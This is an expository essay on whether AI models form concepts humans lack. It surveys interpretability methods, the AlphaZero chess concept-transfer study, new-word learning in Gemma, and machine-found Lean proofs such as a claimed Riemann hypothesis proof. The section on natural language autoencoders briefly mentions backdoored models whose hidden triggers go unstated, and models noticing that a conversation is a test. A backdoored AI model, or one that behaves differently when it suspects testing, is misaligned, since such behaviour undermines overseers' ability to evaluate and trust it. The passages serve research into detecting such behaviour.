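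### Why agreement between models is not enough

Even if all good models converged on the same picture of reality, human concepts could leave out part of it. Many species of bee can see ultraviolet markings on flowers, but that doesn't help us see them. Pierucci and colleagues make the same point about models, which could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human counterpart.

A lack of convergence among models would also leave the question open, because a distinction that appears in only one model might be alien to people or an accident of how that model's training began.

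Some researchers have proposed that the features different networks share are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If so, finding the same features in different networks would be better evidence that people and models represent the world alike. But even if some shared features match, the networks could still have others that people lack.

The tests of convergence also favour familiar distinctions. A language model receives only a picture's caption, so its representation of the picture can match a vision model's only on things that somebody put into words. A distinction that nobody has words for would hardly show up in such a test, even if every vision model made it.

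Methods for looking inside a single model often have a similar bias. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. If researchers label some sentences as true and others as false, the probe may find a pattern that tracks truth, but it cannot find a pattern for which nobody has supplied labels. Another method compares a model's activations on two sets of examples, but researchers must first choose how the sets differ. Both methods look for distinctions that researchers already have in mind, so they do not show how many others the model makes.

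Some methods start without labels but still depend on human assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the sparse autoencoder, a popular method, assumes that a model's features are rarely active and that each one lies along a straight line in the space of activations. The method could miss a feature with a different shape. Researchers also tend to judge such a method by whether people can describe what it finds.

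Pierucci and colleagues call the result a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. A network can organize information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts they already know. The bias in their methods could explain this, so the long list of human concepts found in models is poor evidence that models contain no others. But the bias gives us no reason to believe that alien concepts exist, because researchers would also keep finding familiar concepts if there were no others.

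### Noise and compounds

Researchers can test whether a pattern that nobody can label is a representation or just noise. A representation has to track something and affect what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, add that it must be possible for the representation to be wrong.

In the imaginary model that calls some metal parts "flurg", researchers could record the relevant activations while the model inspects a flurg part, then insert them while it inspects an ordinary one. If the model then calls the ordinary part flurg and otherwise works normally, it has misrepresented that part in a predictable way, which noise could not explain. If its output becomes nonsense, the researchers have probably just disrupted its processing.

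The sceptic might also suspect that the pattern is a compound of familiar concepts. This objection is more serious because networks can store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, so a single pattern may mix several ordinary ones. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that seems about to end but does not, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. They suggest that the model may be tracking something more exact than "overturned expectations", the label we could give to all four.

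Researchers could test whether a phrase fully describes a feature by using it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new examples. If the phrase accounts for 90% of the variation and the remaining 10% is random, the description is good enough. But if the remainder is stable, and altering it changes what the model does, the phrase has left something out. Researchers could then add more familiar concepts to the description. People can learn a distinction that takes five concepts to describe. One that takes 5,000 is too complicated to keep in mind, though it is still made of familiar concepts. The best candidate for an alien concept would be a pattern that no combination of familiar concepts comes close to predicting. Even then, nobody can try every combination, so researchers might later find one that works.

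It is always possible to describe completely how a digital network sorts its inputs. For flurg parts, the description would be an enormous formula in ordinary arithmetic that takes a part's measurements and returns "flurg" or "not flurg". But someone could work through the whole formula, much like running a language model by hand, without learning what flurg parts have in common or why they crack.

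## Finding a machine's concepts and teaching them to people

Flurg parts are imaginary, but some real systems sort things in ways that people can check but not fully explain. Researchers have tried to work out what these systems respond to and, in a few cases, to teach it to people.

### Distinctions that people do not perceive

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists cannot do by looking. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99. The score is the chance that a network, shown one patient from a racial group and one from outside it, rates the first as more likely to belong, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers tested obvious explanations such as body-mass index, which scored only 0.55 alone. The networks also did well on images the researchers had filtered until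 experts could hardly recognize them as scans.

The networks had no new concept of race, since patients supplied the labels, but they used a cue that people had missed. In 2024, William Lotter found that the networks' predictions depended partly on how technicians had taken and processed the X-rays, which differs on average between groups of patients. Nobody had thought of this, but people understood it once they heard it. The rest of the cue may be many faint cues that are too much to take in together, but nothing suggests that any of them is beyond human concepts.

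Brian Lee, Alexander Wiltschko and colleagues published a map of smells in 2023. They trained a neural network to predict a molecule's smell from its structure, using about 5,000 molecules labelled with descriptions such as "fruity" or "grassy". The network's activations give each molecule a position on the map, and molecules that smell alike tend to lie close together even when their structures look quite different. A panel of fifteen trained people then rated 400 molecules that the network had not seen. For 53% of the molecules tested, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the typical panel member's was.

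The directions on this map have no names, but people supplied all the descriptions, so the map organizes distinctions that people can already smell. Wesley Qian and colleagues soon interpreted part of its layout too, finding that molecules tend to be close together on the map if living things can convert them into one another in a few chemical steps. This was another pattern that people had overlooked but could understand.

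The best candidate of this kind for an unfamiliar concept comes from physics. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angles of the two arms and the speeds at which those angles are changing. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues trained a network to predict a double pendulum's motion using only video. They estimated that the network needed 4.7 numbers to keep track of the motion, which is close to four. When they extracted four variables, two roughly followed the angles of the arms. The researchers could not match the other two to anything, although they tried speeds, energies and various combinations.

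The two unnamed variables must depend on the four familiar numbers, because the network computes them from the video and the pendulum's state determines what the video shows. A physicist could replace θ₁ and θ₂ with θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂ without losing any information, and a network may use a far more complicated mixture. The network and the physicist would then have different representations of the same thing, like Vlerick's two creatures locating a point. The formula connecting them may be too long for anyone to understand, but it would contain only familiar quantities.

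### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

None of these experiments tested whether people could learn to make the network's distinctions themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was trained without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first version released in 2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

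They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps with new positions. They also assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

To find directions without using human labels, the researchers relied on the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations of the game and prefers one of them. If the preferred line follows a plan, whatever the plan aims at should be more present in that line than in a worse one. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the weights v with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, that satisfied

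v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where z⁺ₜ lists the activations after move t in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those in the worse line. Some plans aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for these they reversed the inequality.

Suppose a layer had only three units. After one move, the activations are (4, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) in the worse one. After the next move, they are (3, 2, 0) and (2, 5, 0). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy both conditions because they give the preferred line the higher score each time, 4 against 1 and then 3 against 2. Keeping the weights small favours directions like this one, in which most of the weights are zero. In the real network, one of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 units.

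The researchers chose layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something human games do not. They fed 17,184 positions from each kind of game into the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. They also concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly better than the other, disagreed about the best move. A concept that settles such a disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

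Most of the directions the researchers found were of no use. Some matched known concepts, and others applied to only one position. To find teachable concepts, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if the student improved, and they checked that training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

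A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction by combining directions from human games, then by combining the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

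The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any label or verbal explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
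|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero sent the bishop further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six, and still have the advantage. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

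The four grandmasters improved, but the gains are hard to interpret. Four people are a small sample, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, although grandmasters do that anyway. The grandmasters also had no comparison group, whereas the experiment with the network student included one that trained on random positions. A larger study could give some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and see whether they improved as much as the others.

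If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, these were concepts that nobody had thought of, which is the mildest of the three grades. They combine ideas that every strong player knows, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing material, in positions where human principles advise against doing so. The study could hardly have found anything more alien, because it discarded whatever the student, an early version of AlphaZero, could not learn. The discarded 97.6% are not evidence of unteachable concepts either. Many were probably already known, useless or meaningless, and a person given a better explanation might understand a direction that the student failed to learn from examples.

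In the later study *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-level chess network similar to a language model. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward alien representations. This is a possible explanation, but accuracy may also fall because the network has already used control of the centre to choose a move and no longer represents it.

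### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people make up words for such concepts. Chess players already have words like "fork" and "pin", which save them from describing each pattern from scratch. Go players might likewise want a name for whatever lay behind move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised experts and helped AlphaGo win.

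A good new word needs to be precise enough to be informative and general enough to be useful. A listener learns almost nothing from a word like "thing", and nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table. Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would make researchers more careful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A name such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind people that the unit may not track exactly what they mean by sentiment.

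One objection to coining new words for machine concepts is that people can already describe anything new by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this. They allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but the description could be long, and they argue that long descriptions are hard to use. Anyone who had to spell out what a house is every time would struggle to form the idea of a houseboat. Their case for new words therefore needs only concepts that people have not thought of or that take too long to describe, not concepts that are beyond people in principle.

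Having a word for a concept also does not guarantee understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words work best for concepts just beyond what a person already grasps, which is why the AlphaZero study recruited world champions. People could repeat a name for a much more distant concept, like a word borrowed from Eklund's angels, without being able to use it.

### Asking a model what a new word means

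In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on Gemma, a small open model from Google. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before processing it. The researchers added a new word whose embedding started as a copy of the one for a neutral word, such as "accurate". They wrote requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and paired them with answers of a particular kind, such as single sentences. Training then adjusted only the new word's embedding until Gemma tended to give answers like these.

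The researchers did this for seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples for each. Theyrated each new word by how far it moved Gemma's answers from their ordinary form toward the training examples. For the single-sentence word, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, and the new word closed 98% of that gap. The average over all seven words was 92%.

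They then asked Gemma what the words meant, though nobody had given it a definition. It described the word for wrong answers as producing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can easily make up an explanation, so the researchers tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the new word. An accurate description should have the same effect as the word. They used another model, Gemini, to combine Gemma's replies to twelve questions into one description of each word, and these descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average.

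The average hides some failures. One new word, which made Gemma use "like" very often, closed 103% of the gap, slightly overshooting the examples, but its description closed only 32%. The description therefore left out something in the embedding. We know what was missing because the researchers chose the behaviour themselves. If the model had formed the concept on its own, they would have had a weak description and no way to tell what it left out.

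The results were stranger when the researchers asked Gemma for single-word synonyms. For the word that meant one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". A request for "a lack answer" would make little sense to a person, but it cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. It also cut the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A person who reads a model's account of itself may therefore understand every word and still miss how the words affect the model. But the connection is easy to grasp once someone points out that "lack" works as a request for brevity.

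People could already describe all seven kinds of answer. The researchers also taught Gemma a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. This is closer to a machine's own concept, since people can't tell by reading two answers which one Gemini would assign the higher probability. With the new word in the request, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the request included five examples instead. Like the engineers with the flurg parts, people can use the word and check its results but need a machine to apply it. Unlike the engineers, they can say in one sentence what the word means, but they cannot take in the immense calculation behind each probability.

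### Translating internal states into text

To train a new word, researchers must first collect examples of a concept. *Natural language autoencoders* start from a model's activations instead, without anyone choosing what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a list of activations in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

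‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the list of activations, V(h) is the text and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The more the text conveys about the activations, the smaller the error can be.

The researchers compare the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstruction gives 30, the reconstructor has recovered 1 − 30/100 = 0.7 of the variation from the text. The finished systems recovered between 0.6 and 0.8.

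The text can also reveal information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text suggested a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

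The 60–80% figure could overstate how much ordinary English captures of what goes on at that point in the model, because a copy of the model reads the text. The example of "lack" shows that models can respond to English words in ways that people do not, so the verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the text, rearranging its points and translating it into French. Each change reduced the recovered variation only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

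The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries of ordinary passages written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the reconstructions continued to improve. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that a person could understand the text. Training on the summaries also made the verbalizer tend to describe things in familiar terms, and it may do so even when those terms fit badly.

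The text often contains false details. After the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes and claims that recurred in the text for several nearby words were more reliable. The researchers treat the text as a source of ideas to check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the text suggested that the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

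So far, the autoencoders have revealed only ideas that people already have, such as planned rhymes and unstated signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test. The 20–40% of the variation that they miss could include noise, details that did not fit into the text's limit of about 500 words and word parts, or distinctions that English cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the last possibility, and point out that a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, may be unable to state what triggers it even when other tools can detect the trigger. But a trigger may be an ordinary phrase, so a model's failure to put something into words does not show that people would fail too.

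Researchers led by Wes Gurnee, also at Anthropic, used a different method, the *Jacobian lens*, in July 2026. It finds what a model is "poised to verbalize", a phrase quoted in MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), by measuring how small changes in the activations affect what the model later writes. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the later score of the word "banana" by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 in three texts, the average rate is 0.3. A Jacobian is a table of such rates, and the determinant in the Jacobian conjecture is calculated from the same kind of table.

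*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* sets out the steps. The lens multiplies the activations by the averaged Jacobian, then applies the model's own final stages, which rescale the result and convert it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In symbols,

scores = U · norm(J h),

where h is the list of activations, J is the averaged Jacobian, "norm" is the rescaling and U converts the result into scores. If someone asks for the colour of the fruit that monkeys are famous for eating, "banana" might score highly partway through the model's processing, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

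The researchers use the name *J-space* for the activity that the lens can translate into words. They compare it to the *global workspace*, which in one theory of consciousness holds the information that a person can report and reason about. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this information with the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache locate J-space within a band of the model's middle layers and discuss the limits of the comparison with the brain.

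Pierucci and colleagues point out that the distinction between J-space and the rest of a model's activity gives researchers a concrete way to ask how much of that activity can be put directly into words. Activity outside J-space is untranslated, but people may still be able to understand it. Similarly, people cannot report what their posture circuits are doing, yet physiologists can study those circuits and describe them in ordinary terms.

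The lens can also mislead within J-space, because it can display only words the model already has. If a model had the concept of a flurg part, the lens could not display "flurg". It might instead show "brittle", "grey" and "reject", because the concept makes those words more likely, and a reader could easily mistake the list for a definition.

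## Machine proofs that people can check but not follow

Methods for reading a model's activations can miss a concept or give it the wrong name. This is less likely with a complete mathematical proof, because the proof has to contain everything its conclusion depends on. If a machine could reach a result only by using a concept that people lack, its proof would be a good place to look for that concept.

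The most famous machine proof is of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, announced on November 20, 2026, that he had found the proof with Claude. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In a footnote quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he says he also tried generating a written version and "hit 250,000+ pages". That figure is a rough guide at best, because he later apologised for a joke about it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

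The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that wherever else it equals zero, a is ½.

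The positions of these zeros determine how large the error can be in a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. According to Freedom Bunker, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar limit for numbers far too large to check by counting.

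### What Lean confirms

In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to 2k for some whole number k. Given the even numbers 2m and 2n, the author has to supply a whole number whose double is their sum. The author supplies m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel confirms that the rule applies and accepts the proof. If the author had supplied m × n instead, the kernel would have rejected it. The check does not depend on what even numbers are for or why anyone would want the theorem.

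The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organization that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, confirmed his proof. IBTimes Australia and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describe what the verifiers did:

1. They compiled all 175,187 files.
2. They confirmed that the proof used no unproven assumptions beyond the standard ones. Otherwise an author could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line.
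3. They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem at the end of the code matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib.
4. They ran the proof through several separate checking programs.

The last step addresses the worry about using one computer to check another's work. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The kernel also works quite differently from Claude, since it follows exact rules and was not trained on data.

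The third step depends on people. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib. The statement takes only a few lines, so a number theorist can compare it with what Riemann wrote and look up how the library defines the zeta function. People therefore need to understand the statement being proved, but they can leave the steps of the proof to the computer.

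Lean does not check whether a paper in English describes the same proof as the code. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof and a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works may have studied a different proof.

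Lean code also doesn't show why a proof works. It shows which rule justifies each step, but not which of its millions of steps matter or why anyone would have thought of them. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so checking and understanding went together. After Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that they "are now clearly two quite different things" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*).

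### Looking for new ideas in the code

Alpöge's four-page note partly explains how the proof works. According to the long extracts in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a simpler, related version of the hypothesis.

Stepanov's problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root, in the way that (x − 2)³ has 2 as a root three times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repetitions, so if each of N solutions is a root m times, N is at most D/m. If D = 1,000 and m = 50, there are at most 20 solutions.

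Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating, but nobody knows a way to differentiate whole numbers that would let them adapt Stepanov's argument to the primes. Alpöge and Claude instead used *theta lifts*, operations known for decades that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of theta lifts takes the place of the repeated roots in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested that for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

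Humans developed all the ingredients in this account, and the new idea is a way of combining them. But Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense, so he cannot say whether the other 17 million lines contain stranger ideas.

Other mathematicians have given first impressions. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with. From a first look, he thinks the new proof has "completely different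 ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

Caraiani is right about the foundations, but new concepts usually rest on old ones. Negative numbers, for example, were a new concept even though they rest on the counting numbers. A better sign of a new concept would be a new definition that was very useful in proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis says that two definitions were the real advance in his most innovative paper, rather than its theorem. One of them later became the "magic ingredient" in his solution to a classical problem. If Claude invented a definition like that, it is somewhere in the code, and mathematicians may value it more than the theorem.

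### Whether the proof is too long to understand

A person could read all seventeen million lines in about 16 years, at one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day. They would not understand the proof at that speed, particularly since a single line of Lean can make the computer work out several small steps by itself.

The code is also much longer than the mathematics in it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. At that rate, Alpöge's code would correspond to about 8,100 pages of ordinary mathematics. The comparison is rough because different systems write code of different lengths. The true figure could well be lower, since Alpöge says his code "is full of garbage" and that most of the argument will probably turn out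 to be unnecessary.

Even if every line were necessary, the proof would be a finite chain of steps in a language that people designed, each applying a rule that people chose. Claude can introduce new definitions, but it has to build them from earlier definitions and the basic rules of Lean, so a person can always look up what a term means. The proof is therefore at most de facto ineffable, like the distances between the grains of sand. The same is true of any Lean proof, however long it is and whatever wrote it, so no Lean proof could contain a thought that people could not represent at all.

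Even before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians had some that no single person could fully grasp. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which took mathematicians several decades and thousands of pages to prove. He expects a "village" of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs in the same way. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in 2019 that he believed no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*.

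Those proofs differ from the new one because somebody once understood each part well enough to write it. Buzzard, who helped verify Alpöge's code, says mathematicians know the new proof is correct but do not know what it is. Mathematicians trying to understand it have no author to consult except Claude.

### How people digest a machine's proof

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says people might fail to understand a proof either because it is poorly explained or because it is so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes his comments, which come from interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement.

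OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was poorly explained. Mathematicians often read longer papers, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that this one was "not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

People understood several other results from 2026 much faster. One answered a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row, one unit apart, give 99 such pairs, while a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. Erdős knew of other grids that give even more, but he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. In May, an OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed this limit. The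 newsletter writer Alberto writes that mathematicians published remarks on the result and praised its ideas.

The Jacobian counterexample was short enough for anyone to check, but seeing where it came from took more work. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked through it in a long exchange with another AI model, GPT-5.6, trying to make it look less miraculous.

In October, researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method's running time must also grow exponentially, at least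 as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

Each of these three results gives people an object to examine, whether an arrangement of points, a polynomial map or a method for solving 3-SAT. They can try it on small cases, change it and see when it stops working. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is a claim about infinitely many zeros, and its proof does not produce any single object that people could test. People's quick understanding of the other results is therefore only weak evidence that they will understand this one.

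Mathematicians have been slower to understand OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture is about which features of a geometric shape come from polynomial equations. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had removed some technical difficulties from his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Kim can use the theorem without following its proof, much as the engineers can use "flurg", but he does understand what the theorem states.

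Tao calls the work of making sense of such results *digestion*, which Nautilus explains as absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context. Lean makes some of this work easier. Because the code records which results each step uses, a program can trace everything the final theorem depends on and discard the rest. Mathematicians can then draw a *blueprint*, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. They usually draw it before they write the code, but here they would have to draw it from the finished code.

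A blueprint of the Riemann proof would show which lemmas support many others, and a new idea is most likely to be in one of those. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also suggests studying such a proof one part at a time. AI can help with this, and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects that models may become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs.

Mathematicians may also come to understand why the hypothesis is true without following Claude's proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a proof, more than 900 pages long, that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news article in which Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, says that the draft takes a completely different approach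 and has no major gaps. If Conrad is right, ordinary human concepts are enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if Claude's proof uses others.

### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Long before Lean existed, mathematicians argued about proofs they could not work through in full. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976, using over a thousand hours of computer time.

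Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered one with the fewest regions. Such a map cannot contain a region with exactly three neighbours. If it did, someone could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving at least one for the region, so the map would not need five. They found a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that every such map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement could be removed in a similar way, so no such map can exist.

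The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof. People believed the result partly because a computer had run a program and reported success. He thought this made the argument more like an experiment than a traditional proof, and he argued that mathematicians who accepted it were changing what they meant by "proof". Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey an argument to check it, but that being surveyable is not what makes it a proof.

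Later work mostly settled the question of trust. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that the proof checker Coq could verify in full. Tymoczko's point that belief in the theorem depended on machines still applied, but by then the machines were more reliable than most human referees.

Tao points out in the interviews that the four-color theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, half a century after Appel and Haken proved it. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison takes a position close to Tymoczko's and says that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read would not count as a proof for him. De Moura is closer to Teller and would call such a proof a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first.

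Yet people can understand each part of the four-colour proof. A student can learn the strategy in an afternoon and, with enough patience, check any one of the arrangements. People lack only a reason why all the cases give the same result, and such a reason may not exist.

### Ideas that would shorten a proof

Someone could reply that understanding a proof means having a concept that makes it short, and that people might be unable to form that concept. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could work out the result again from the idea. If so, a person could read every line of a proof and still not understand it.

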